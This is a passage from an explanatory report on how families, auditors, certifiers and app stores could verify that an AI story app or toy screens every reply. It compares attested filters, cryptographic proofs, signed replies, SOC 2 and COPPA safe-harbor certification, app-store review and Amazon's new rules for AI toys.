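Parents could also use a checking program from someone other than the deployer, such as a consumer group. It couldn't block a reply if the toy spoke first, but it could report every reply that lacked a valid proof, as long as the toy gave it access to transcripts and attestations. A small number of families would be enough. Suppose 1 percent of replies went to families with the checker, and the company sent 300 replies without valid proof to customers at random. The chance that the checker would miss them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The example app sends 300 replies in just over two minutes. The families'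 devices check each reply after it arrives, so the company couldn't easily tell which families to treat better. The checker would still miss an unprotected route that none of these families used, such as the Polish version.

### Other ways to prove something about a reply

Outsiders could also get evidence from a cryptographic proof of the filter's computation, from a supplier that signs the replies it has filtered, or from an attestable audit, which links a reply to a model's test results.

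| Method | What it proves | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested filter | The published wrapper produced this reply | Hardware maker, reviewers of the wrapper | About a second per reply and $0.19 an hour, plus the filter | Working demonstration on hardware that anyone can rent |
| Attestable audit | The model that wrote this reply got a certain score on a certain test | Hardware maker, author of the test | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU | Research prototype |
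| Cryptographic proof of the computation | A particular filter gives this verdict on this text | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound | Dozens of times the cost of running the filter | Research prototypes |
| Signed reply | The supplier stands behind this exact text | Supplier | Almost nothing | Prototype |

Attestable audits address quality, which Proof-of-Guardrail does not. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a model's owner loads the model into an enclave and an auditor loads the test, and neither can see what the other loaded. The auditor keeps the test secret so that the owner can't prepare the model for its questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. Later, when the model answers a user from an enclave, the attestation ties the reply to that model and its score.

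An attestable audit of the story model would not show that a filter checked any particular reply, but the auditor could test the filter instead. A consumer group could assemble a few thousand frightening or sexual passages, keep them secret, and have an enclave run the filter on them and publish the share it catches. If the example app's attestations then contained the same filter's hash, families would know that the filter ran and how well it did on the test. So far, nobody seems to have combined attestable audits with proof that a filter ran, but both systems use the same kind of enclave.

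A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to the filter's weights (the numbers that determine its verdicts), which fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it computes a proof that the committed weights give a particular verdict on a particular text. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing the mathematical checks, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. As *zkComposer* (2026) explains, if the company published the weights, users could check the answer by rerunning the model.

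These proofs used to be too slow to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a lighter method that commits to the model's intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network, so it spot-checks the computation instead of proving all of it.

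Complete proofs have also become much cheaper. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the run. A filter is a good candidate for such a proof because it can be small and its verdict can be a single word. If the time and cost fall in proportion to the model's size and the length of the text, proving an 8-billion-parameter filter's verdict on a 400-token story would take a little over two seconds and cost about 0.16 cents. The example app's proofs would then cost a bit more than $300 a day. That estimate is probably optimistic, but such proofs are no longer out of the question for a small company.

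Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are public, as Llama Guard 3's are. The proofs for the larger model were about 140 megabytes each, a size more practical for an auditor than for an AI teddy bear. Sable's proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its top-ranked next word matched the original's only 86.3 percent of the time. A company that converted its filter this way would have to measure the catch rate again.

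Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and Solberg puts its proofs at about 18.8 megabytes. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives its proving time per GPU as 71 to 93 times what a standard server needs to read the same text. By default, each proof covers only the single word the model ranks first after a given text. That is about all a filter's verdict requires, though it would be a drawback for proving a whole story.

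For a public filter, a proof adds less than it seems to, because an auditor can rerun the filter with a small fraction of the computation. Neither a rerun nor a proof that arrives later can show whether the company ran the filter before the child heard the story. Song points out that, in general, such a proof shows that somebody holds a correct computation, but not when or where it took place. A company could skip the filter in the evening, run it overnight and produce valid proofs in the morning. The proof has to arrive with the reply to show that screening came first.

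Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when a filter is private, like the moderation system that FoloToy says it developed itself. FoloToy could prove that the same filter had judged every reply without publishing the filter. But the proof would cover only the filter. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems for language models prove the computation of a single run and leave out the rest of the process. Families or an auditor would still have to check that the text in the proof was the text the toy spoke. A proof from the story model's supplier would not cover the deployer's filter either. The first version of Song's design leaves out separate classifiers, and Song suggests giving each its own commitment.

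Signed replies are the simplest option. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that a model supplier attach a digital signature covering both the request and the reply. If a trusted company between the supplier and the app then filters or edits the text, it adds a signed receipt linking the original to the new version. An app can require a signature, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned reply. For streamed replies, the signature also shows whether someone removed, reordered or cut off parts of the text.

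Song objects that a signed receipt comes from the party suspected of cheating. This objection is strong when the question is whether a supplier ran the model it advertised, but here the suspect is the deployer. If the supplier runs the filter and signs the result, the signature comes from a separate company with much more to lose than a story app has to gain. Guan's signature would not by itself show that a filter ran, so the supplier would also have to sign the filter's name, version and verdict.

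The supplier's filter may be too general for bedtime stories. Also, if the example app added a child's name or a pause for the artificial voice after the supplier had signed the text, the hash would no longer match. The app could attach its own receipt for the change, but families would then be trusting the deployer again. It would be better for the app to make all such edits first and then send the finished text to the supplier for filtering and signing. Guan has built only a prototype and tested it locally.

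### What companies can use today

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS offered in May 2026. Google and AWS rented out enclaves, but none of the four companies returned an attestation with replies from its ordinary model API. Ansari rates attestation as two to three years from general use, and attributes the delay to product decisions, not missing technology. The paper puts zero-knowledge proofs and signed evidence for each output roughly five to ten years away. The closest feature on sale was a signature that Anthropic and Google attach to their models' reasoning so that they can recognise it when a customer sends it back.

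Microsoft already has a confidential inference service that runs models inside enclaves, and similar work is under way at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Shiina and colleagues, writing in November. The estimate for zero-knowledge proofs looks too pessimistic for something as small as a filter, given Solberg's measurements. OpenAI has also described a system called Private Safety Processing, which reviews prompts and replies under zero data retention and passes on only limited safety signals. A supplier could use something similar to filter children's stories without storing them, but families would have to receive the signals to benefit from them.

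Ansari also finds that most of the twenty methods work well only if the deployer cooperates. None is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, though attestation is one of three that offer partial protection. The example app's company is a far weaker adversary. It can't forge Amazon's signatures, and the realistic worry is that it will send some replies without passing them through the enclave.

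The company could rent an enclave now, publish a wrapper and attach an attestation to every reply without waiting for its model supplier, whichever model writes the stories. It would also need someone outside the company to read the wrapper's code, publish the expected measurement and repeat the review after each update. Parents can't do that, and consumer groups have few programmers to spare, so the company would probably pay for the review itself.

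## Certificates, paid auditors and the record of children's privacy programmes

A company that wants outsiders to believe a claim about its software usually pays an accountant, a security firm or an industry body to check it and issue a certificate. The company can show the certificate to customers who would never read its code or logs. The example app's owners could order one next week. The certificate's value would depend on what the examiner looked at and how willing the examiner was to fail a paying customer. Private bodies have been certifying American children's websites and apps for about 25 years, and their record provides evidence on the second point.

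### What different certificates cover

The sentence "We screen every reply" on the example app's product page is a declaration. Nobody outside the company has checked it.

SOC 2 is the best-known outside review of software companies. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the rules. An accountant examines a company's description of its system and its controls, which are the procedures and software it uses to prevent problems. The controls can concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

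For the example app, a Type I auditor might read the code and confirm that on 1 March the app was built to send every draft through the filter. If the filter broke down on 2 March, the report would still be correct. A Type II auditor might cover March to August, pick replies from different days and check that each has a verdict. This comes much closer to testing what the company promised, but the result depends on the sample. If 5 percent of replies had no verdict, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have a 28 percent chance of missing the problem (0.95²⁵), and would almost certainly miss a two-hour outage. Auditors often test an automatic control only once and then check that nobody has changed the software, since a program normally does the same thing every time. That assumption is wrong for a filter that lets drafts through unchecked when it is slow.

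The company also chooses what the auditor examines. Of the five subjects a SOC 2 report can cover, only security is required. An auditor who looked only at security might test who can log in to the servers and never test the filter. The most relevant subject is processing integrity, which includes whether a system processes everything it is supposed to.

Parents would probably see only a badge, because companies usually show the full report to business customers under a confidentiality agreement. The badge can also mislead, because a SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, and a company would still have a report if its auditor found that the filter had failed several times. The Journal of Accountancy stresses in a podcast that a SOC 2 report is not a certification.

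ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers a company's management system for AI: its policies, the people responsible for them, its risk assessments and its internal reviews. Firms that issue certificates for the standard can seek accreditation from a higher body, as the American audit firm Schellman did, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. Accreditation is useful, but it doesn't change what the certificate covers. The example app's company could find that 5 percent of replies skip the filter, record this as an accepted risk, and quite possibly keep its certificate.

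| Evidence | What somebody outside the company checked | What a parent learns about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nothing | The company says it runs |
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the chosen controls on one date | If the filter was included, the app was set up to use it that day |
| SOC 2 Type II | Operation of the chosen controls over months | If the filter was included, it ran on the replies the auditor sampled |
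| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's way of managing AI | Somebody is responsible for it and reviews its risks |

AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, comes closer to covering the content filter itself. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls and says it is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The audit firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says ISO 42001 deals with high-level governance, while AIUC-1 focuses on the agents themselves. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is working with AIUC on an AI certification that is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

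LatticeFlow AI's list of controls for AIUC-1 includes alerts that flag high-risk outputs for human review, continuous monitoring of outputs, and third-party testing for harmful outputs. The third-party tests could give parents a fair idea of how the whole app behaves. But the monitoring has to cover every defined category of risk, not necessarily every reply. The leaky app, whose filter checks 95 percent of replies for every category, might well meet that requirement.

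### What COPPA requires

AIUC-1 is too new to have a track record. COPPA's certificates have a long record, but they cover children's data, not what a product says to children.

COPPA requires a commercial website or online service to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining COPPA*). The FTC's COPPA rule also requires companies to let parents review and delete the data collected, to keep it secure, and not to demand more of it than an activity needs. The FTC's amendments (2025) added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, to the rule's definition of personal information, which matters for talking toys.

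The rule does cover filters in one place, but there they apply to what children themselves write. A company that lets children post messages isn't considered to be collecting their personal information if it takes reasonable measures to delete "all or virtually all" of it before the posts become public. Until 2013 the standard was 100 percent deletion, which the FTC relaxed so that companies could use automated filters.

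COPPA allows industry groups and other private bodies to run "safe harbor" programmes. A programme writes its own guidelines, and the FTC approves them if they protect children at least as well as the COPPA rule does. The programme must then assess every member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. In return, the FTC treats certified members as complying with COPPA, so a certificate has both legal and marketing value. The FTC's *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Final Rule* (2025) puts the number of companies subject to COPPA at about 6,140 and the number of programmes at six.

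One of the six is the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* lists what a programme must be able to assess, including parental consent, age checks, data security and deletion. The list does not include a filter for bedtime stories, so the example app could earn a children's privacy certificate without anyone asking whether its filter was switched on. Some parents would surely take the certificate to mean that the stories are safe.

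### TRUSTe and Aristotle

TRUSTe was one of the first companies to sell privacy seals for websites, including a COPPA seal. It told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped this annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, keep fuller records of its children's programme and report on it in more detail, and it remained an approved COPPA safe harbor.

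Like the example app, TRUSTe had promised to check every case. Visitors couldn't tell which sites it had skipped, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had rechecked the site. The penalty was also small, at less than $200 for each skipped review, which may well be less than the reviews would have cost.

The reviews that TRUSTe did carry out had gaps too. In 2017 it paid $100,000 to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general, who said that some of its scans for tracking software on customers' websites left out most or all of the pages meant for children.

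Before these cases, the economist Benjamin Edelman had compared websites that held TRUSTe's general privacy seal with other sites, using a database that recorded which sites sent spam or spread malicious software. In a paper published in 2011, Edelman reported that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, and suggested that the cause was adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, under this explanation, the companies with the most to gain from buying one are those that customers have reason to distrust.

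In 2021 the FTC removed a safe harbor programme for the first time. Aristotle International had run the programme since 2012. Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members enough. The agency found Aristotle's answer inadequate and told the company that staff would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June. Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund their own supervisors.

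Levine's argument applies to every safe harbor, since all of them depend on fees from members. A programme that fails a member loses the fee and perhaps drives the member to a competitor, while the children who benefit from strict reviews pay nothing. This conflict of interest is a reason to expect lax reviews, but neither it nor the two bad programmes show that the others were lax, which could only be established by testing the products they certified.

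### How certified apps behaved

Irwin Reyes and six colleagues did so in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, published in 2018. They took 5,855 popular free Android apps from the part of Google's app store meant for families and put each one through the same procedure:

1. They installed the app on a real phone with a modified version of Android, which recorded whenever the app read sensitive data such as the phone's location.
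2. A program tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes, standing in for a child.
3. Monitoring software on the phone recorded everything the app sent over the internet, including much of the encrypted traffic.
4. The researchers searched this traffic for personal information and for numbers that identify the phone, and noted which companies received them.

The random tapping also tested whether apps verified parental consent. If a program pressing buttons at random can get through a consent screen with no parent present, the app hasn't verified that a parent agreed.

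About 57 percent of the apps potentially violated COPPA. Just under 5 percent sent location or contact details without consent, and 40 percent sent personal information without standard encryption. Roughly 19 percent passed data to advertising or analytics software whose terms banned its use in children's apps. Most of the problems came from ready-made components like these, and many developers had not switched on the settings for children. Companies that build on AI models may likewise fail to switch on their suppliers' safety settings.

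The researchers found safe harbor certificates for only a little over 200 of the apps. Potential violations were common among the certified apps too, and as a group they were not clearly better than the rest.

The word "potentially" matters because COPPA allows an app to send an identifying number without consent for internal purposes such as fixing crashes, and researchers can't tell from traffic alone what the recipient does with it. The comparison also can't show what certification achieved, because the companies that sought it may have differed from the others to begin with, and might have done worse without it. Still, parents rely on certificates to identify apps that follow the rules, and by this measure the certificates barely helped them.

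Later studies found broadly similar results. In 2020 Fangwei Zhao and colleagues tested 451 apps that preschool children used and found that about two thirds sent identifying numbers to other companies. In 2023 Ruoxi Sun and colleagues examined about 20,000 apps from Google's store and found tracking software in 81 percent of those designed for children. An app can contain such software without using it, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others. Neither study repeated the comparison between certified and uncertified apps, so the evidence for it comes mainly from one study of apps that are now more than eight years old.

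Reyes and colleagues could do all this without anyone's permission because privacy violations are visible in the data a phone sends. Skipped filter checks can't be detected that way, so a lax certifier of filters could stay in business far longer than a lax certifier of privacy.

### The 2025 changes

Researchers used to have trouble finding out which apps held a certificate, because not every programme published a list. The 2025 amendments require each programme to list every member and certified product on its website and to update the list every six months. The lists were due in July 2025, before the general compliance date of 22 April 2026.

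A public list makes false claims easier to catch. In 2020 the FTC settled a case with Miniclip, a games company that had kept claiming membership of CARU's programme for about four years after its membership ended. The FTC also requires programmes to name the certified products, because the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which runs a programme for video games, warned that parents might assume everything a member sells is certified. If a programme has certified an app for only one operating system, the list must show that.

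In their annual reports to the FTC, programmes must now name all members and those that left, describe their business model, including any other services they sell, and include copies of complaints about violations. They must also explain how they decide whom to discipline. But they don't have to report a problem that a member fixed promptly without being disciplined. ESRB had argued that reporting every correction would scare companies away. That concern is reasonable, but a programme that finds many faults, all promptly fixed without discipline, could send in much the same report as one that finds none.

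Every three years, programmes must also report on the technology and methods they use to assess members. This could expose a programme that reads privacy policies but never runs the apps. However, the FTC expects the work to take each programme only about three hours a year, and it declined to set minimum standards because the technology changes.

Parents will see little of this beyond the member lists. One commenter asked the FTC to make programmes publish their yearly assessments. The agency refused, partly because the assessments can contain trade secrets and partly because a programme might search less thoroughly for problems if it had to publish its assessments. The annual reports are also confidential.

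The FTC also asked the public about conflicts of interest. One commenter objected that some programmes sell consulting to the companies they assess, and another said that any programme profits from having more members. ESRB denied that the conflict was inherent and pointed to the FTC's supervision. CARU replied that its members pay only for the review and don't have to buy anything else. The FTC decided that fuller reports were enough and did not change how programmes are paid, although one of its officials had called the conflict clear four years earlier.

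The amendments also made explicit that programmes must review members' security practices. kidSAFE objected that this was beyond its competence, and ESRB said it would turn programmes into "data security system auditors", but CARU said it had done such reviews for over 20 years. Any programme that struggles to review security would need to hire people with quite different skills before it could check an AI filter.

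Germano predicted in *Starting Today*, a post for BBB National Programs on the April compliance date, that regulators would now ask whether protections were "effective in practice". BBB National Programs sells help with meeting that test. Nobody appears to have published data yet on whether certified apps behave better under the new rules.

### The accusations against Delve

Business customers rely on SOC 2 reports much as parents rely on seals. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies get through SOC 2 audits quickly. In March 2026, the anonymous article *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without checking. The writer was a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

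Delve denies this. According to The American Bazaar, the company says it doesn't issue audit reports, but collects information and passes it to independent auditors, whom clients may choose themselves. It also says that what the article calls fake evidence is a set of templates. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarity between reports to standard industry templates. The founders called the article part of a "coordinated smear campaign" and said it relied on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context.

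The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and several clients said they were moving to competitors. Delve dropped some audit firms from its network and offered clients free repeat audits, and its chief executive said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The chief executive was admitting to poor quality but not to fraud. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusations, so they remain unproven.

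Whoever is right about Delve, the problem is wider than one company. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA's head of ethics, Carl Mayes, says that some accounting firms are "leaning too heavily" on compliance platforms. The AICPA is concerned about audits in which different clients get identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, which it says break professional standards. For the example app, a copied report would be nearly worthless even if every sentence in it were true, because a template for ordinary software companies is unlikely to include a test of a filter for bedtime stories.

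The law firm Jackson Lewis, in *The Delve Scandal* (2026), warns companies not to treat a supplier's SOC 2 report as a "check-the-box" exercise. Unlike a parent, a large company can follow that advice by having its security staff read the report and ask questions.

### The case for paying private certifiers

Despite this record, there are good reasons to use private certifiers. The most obvious is the size of the job. The government would need more than 120 full-time staff to spend 40 hours a year on each of the 6,140 companies under COPPA, while under the safe harbor system the companies pay for the work.

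Private firms can also hire specialists and start quickly. The example app's owners could probably have an auditor at work within weeks, whereas the FTC took until 2014 to act on reviews that TRUSTe began skipping in 2006. The Journal of Accountancy points to accountants' independence rules and strict licensing system. A licensed auditor who signs a false report risks losing the right to practise, a risk that a new AI testing firm does not face.

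Companies may also be more open with a reviewer they have hired. If the example app's engineers know that the filter sometimes times out, they are more likely to tell an auditor who will help them fix it than an inspector who can fine them. A certifier that gets the fault fixed before launch protects children even if it never punishes anyone.

These advantages come from private firms doing the work. They don't require the company under review to choose the firm and pay it directly.

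### Changing who chooses and pays

The best evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's regulator, covering 473 plants, and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

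For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

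A similar system for children's apps could require every company that wants a certificate to pay into a pool, with smaller companies paying less. An independent body, or the FTC, would draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. The auditor would get the same fee whether the app passed or failed, and couldn't sell the company anything else for a few years.

A drawback of random assignment is that companies can no longer shop around for a lower price or for an auditor who knows their kind of product, and a specialist in video games may not be good at assessing a talking toy bear. Separate lists for different products would help, though with only six safe harbor programmes, some lists would be very short. Pooled payment is probably easier to introduce, but it would not be enough by itself, because lenient auditors would get more work from the pool if companies still picked their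 auditors.

Re-inspection requires the least change, because companies could still hire whom they like. If a programme skipped the annual review for 20 of its 200 members, re-inspecting 20 members at random would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one skipped review. The penalty would also have to be large enough to deter programmes from skipping reviews, and TRUSTe's arguably wasn't.

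Accounting firms already have their work reviewed by other accountants every few years. The AICPA now advises reviewers who suspect copied SOC 2 reports to compare about five audits from different partners, and it has experts check some of the reviewers' conclusions. The comparison is a sensible test for copying and takes little work, but the firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer, so reviewers have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they review.

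Insurance could give certifiers a financial reason to reject bad products, because an insurer loses money if it has to pay for harm caused by a product it certified. AIUC plans to combine audits and certificates with insurance for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). This would probably work better for business software, where a mistake can cost a customer millions, than for a story app. A child's nightmares after an unscreened story are unlikely to lead to a claim, so the insurer would have little reason to count the replies that skipped the filter.

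In Gujarat, the second team could put its own instruments in the same chimney. But an inspector who comes back to the example app in June can't check whether the filter ran in March, so a certifier would have to require tamper-evident logs for certification.

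## App stores, marketplaces and model suppliers as inspectors

The example app's owners can replace an auditor they find too strict, but they can't replace Apple, because in most countries families with iPhones can get the app only through Apple's store. The app also can't generate stories without a model supplier. App stores, model suppliers and marketplaces such as Amazon can refuse a product because its maker hasn't answered their questions. They can do this before anyone has proved that the product harmed a child, whereas a regulator generally needs evidence that the company broke a law.

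Gatekeepers also have power over companies that are hard to sue. Apple, for example, can remove an app even if it can't reach the developer. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, wrote to the makers of AI image apps in the two big app stores. The developers gave addresses in countries including Armenia and Pakistan. Many never replied, and emails to two of them bounced.

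So far, though, gatekeepers have mostly used this power after journalists or campaigners pointed out a problem.

### What app reviewers can see

Apple's staff try out apps before the store publishes them, with help from automated checks. Google relies more heavily on automation and says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app. Apple reviewed about 7.77 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.93 million of them, about a quarter, according to its transparency report. Google says it kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules out of its store in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. These figures don't show how many bad apps the stores miss. Google's number could have fallen because people submitted fewer bad apps or because Google caught fewer of them.

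Google's and Apple's app stores both have rules that apply to AI-generated content. Google requires developers to prevent their apps from generating prohibited material and to let users report offensive replies within the app. It also advises developers to test their AI features and keep records of the tests, which it may ask to see. Apple mostly applies its general bans on offensive and sexual material. It tells developers to account for chatbots when answering its age-rating questions. Since November 2025, it has also required apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Neither store requires developers to prove that a filter checks every reply.

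A reviewer would have trouble checking that anyway. Apple has said its review team has more than 500 people. If 500 people had split the 2024 submissions equally, each would have handled about 68 per working day, or one every seven minutes. In that time a reviewer might read three of the example app's stories. The fully screened app and the unfiltered app compared earlier both deliver 0.2 percent bad replies, so the reviewer would have about a 0.6 percent chance of seeing one in either. A seven-minute review would also have missed Kumma's worst replies, which came only after ten minutes or more.

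If an app requires a login, the company can also identify the reviewer's account, because Apple asks the developer to supply a demo account for the review. A dishonest company could therefore apply its content filter only to that account, with much less effort than Volkswagen needed to make its cars recognise an emissions test. Apple forbids developers to hide features from reviewers, but it can enforce that rule only if it discovers the violation.

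Even an honest company's filter can change the day after Apple approves the app, because the filter runs on the company's server and the app mostly displays text sent from there. An employee could loosen a setting, or the company's account with the filter's vendor could run out of credit, without any change to the app on families' phones. Apple reviews each new version of an app, but these changes don't require a new version. Apple's rule against apps that download code to change their own features doesn't help either, because the phone downloads only stories.

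### Privacy labels and real traffic

Apple's and Google's app stores already show customers what developers say about one thing customers can't see, which is the kinds of data an app collects. Apple introduced these privacy labels in 2020 and Google followed in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves. Since researchers can record what an app actually sends, the labels are a good test of how carefully stores check what developers tell them.

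In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) examined 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple doesn't let outside software control the headset, so they built a Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and keyboard, and used it to operate each app for 20 minutes while they recorded its traffic. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 sent data that the developer had not properly disclosed in the privacy policy, the privacy label or the manifest, a file that Apple's checks can read. The developers of 64 apps had stated on the label that the app did not collect data that it in fact sent. Of the 84 apps with a manifest, 23 sent data to known tracking companies although the developer had declared that the app did no tracking.

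Apple reproduced the findings after the researchers reported them. It evidently had the means to check these apps, and either hadn't done so or had approved them anyway.

Studies of Google's labels have produced very different results. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, ran 2,441 labelled apps from the Spanish version of Google's store for five minutes each and found undeclared practices in 7.7 percent. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that 81 percent of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their practices. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Moran and colleagues warn that their comparison with the labels covered few categories of data. When they compared traffic with privacy policies, which allowed them to check more categories, the share with omissions rose to 22.5 percent.

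*PrivPRISM* describes another study that compared apps' labels without examining their traffic. Of more than 100,000 apps that were in both stores, 60 percent declared different practices in each. A mismatch doesn't always mean that a label is false, because the stores define some categories differently and an app's two versions may behave differently, but it is hard to explain a rate of 60 percent that way.

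Many of the wrong labels are probably honest mistakes. Most of the undisclosed data that Xiong and colleagues found went to outside companies whose ready-made components the developers had built into their apps. The researchers reported their findings to the makers of 119 apps and got ten replies, four of which relied on what those outside companies had written about their components. The owner of a story app could similarly read about a filter in the supplier's documentation and wrongly tell parents that it is on.

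A store could add a line to its labels stating whether an app filters every reply. Parents would at least find the promise in a standard place, and a false entry would give the store a reason to remove the app. But nobody could check the entry by inspecting the phone's traffic, as Xiong and colleagues did for privacy labels, because the filter runs on the company's server and leaves no trace in that traffic.

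### Apps that undress people

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude one. Google's policy even mentions apps that "claim to undress people". The Tech Transparency Project looked for such apps twice in 2026, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist:

| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| How it found the apps | Searches, plus a list from CNBC | Top ten results for seven search terms |
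| Apps in Apple's store that could undress women | 47 | 18 of 46 |
| Apps in Google's store that could undress women | 55 | 20 of 49 |
| Removed by Apple afterwards | 28, by Apple's count | 15 |
| Removed by Google afterwards | 31 | 7 |

*Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project's January investigation, found 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores. It correctly concludes that the apps "evidently made it through" review, but reviewers may never have seen them undress anyone. Many looked like ordinary photo editors, and some may have changed after approval.

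Some developers may also not have known what their apps could produce. Masaki Matsushita, whose app used xAI's model Grok, told the Tech Transparency Project that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". Matsushita then tightened the moderation settings. If a store had asked beforehand whether the app could undress people, Matsushita might have sincerely said no.

The investigators behind the April results searched for words such as "undress" and "deepnude", so their figure of about 40 percent does not apply to AI apps in general. But apps with more innocent descriptions also do badly. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores. The researchers could make nude images without the subject's consent in 109 of them, and another 16 refused only some attempts.

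Two of the January tests show that an app can have a content filter and still fail to protect users. AI Dress Up, which Google's store listed as suitable for all ages, blurred a nude image and displayed the warning "+18 content detected", but let the user "tap to view" it. WonderSnap's iPhone version refused a request to show a woman dancing topless, while its Android version produced the video, so the developer evidently had a safeguard that worked, but not in every version of the app.

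Some apps improved after the first investigation. By the spring, DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart no longer produced nude images, although they still put women in bikinis, which the Tech Transparency Project considers a breach of Google's rules. Collart said it had been adding OpenAI's moderation tool to screen users' requests and its own checks to screen the results. The refusals in the new tests are consistent with that account, but a switch to a stricter model could also explain them.

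The stores responded quickly once they had a list of apps. In January Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several. In April its spokesperson said the company investigates "when violations of our policies are reported to us". Neither store explained how the apps had passed review. Three months after the first removals, both stores were still running advertisements for such apps, and their search boxes suggested terms that led to more of them. A few employees could have repeated the investigators' searches and tests in a week or two, so it seems nobody at either company was assigned to look for these apps.

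### Amazon's rule for AI toys

After PIRG and NBC News found toys giving sexual or violent replies, Amazon announced in December 2026 that brands need its approval to sell AI toys. Constantin's *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (2026) reports that brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws and get parents' consent where the law requires it. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) adds that approved toys must filter content, give parents controls, and let them see and erase what the toy has stored about their child. Amazon has made a filter a condition of sale, whereas OpenAI's rules only mention filters among the steps a deployer may take.

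The children's advocacy group Fairplay says Amazon removed products from eight brands: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. Fairplay's Rachel Franz welcomed the removals but told Giella that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks". It remains unclear how Amazon will approve toys in future, and Fairplay wants the company to explain.

Amazon's announced requirements omit nearly all the details that matter for checking a promise to screen every reply. Amazon may have someone talk to each toy for an hour, or accept a form on which the brand ticks "content filtering". It is also unclear whether a brand must reapply when it changes its model, and whether a filter that checks 95 percent of replies would be enough.

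Amazon's practice with other risky products gives only a rough idea. It puts AI toys in the same group as life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers, for which TechSpot lists three kinds of evidence that it may accept, depending on the product:

- Extra liability insurance would help an injured customer get compensation, but it would show nothing about the filter.
- A single test by an outside laboratory would have the same weakness as app review, because the toymaker can change its server the next day.
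- Repeated testing would be much better, especially if the laboratory bought the toys from ordinary stock and used ordinary accounts.

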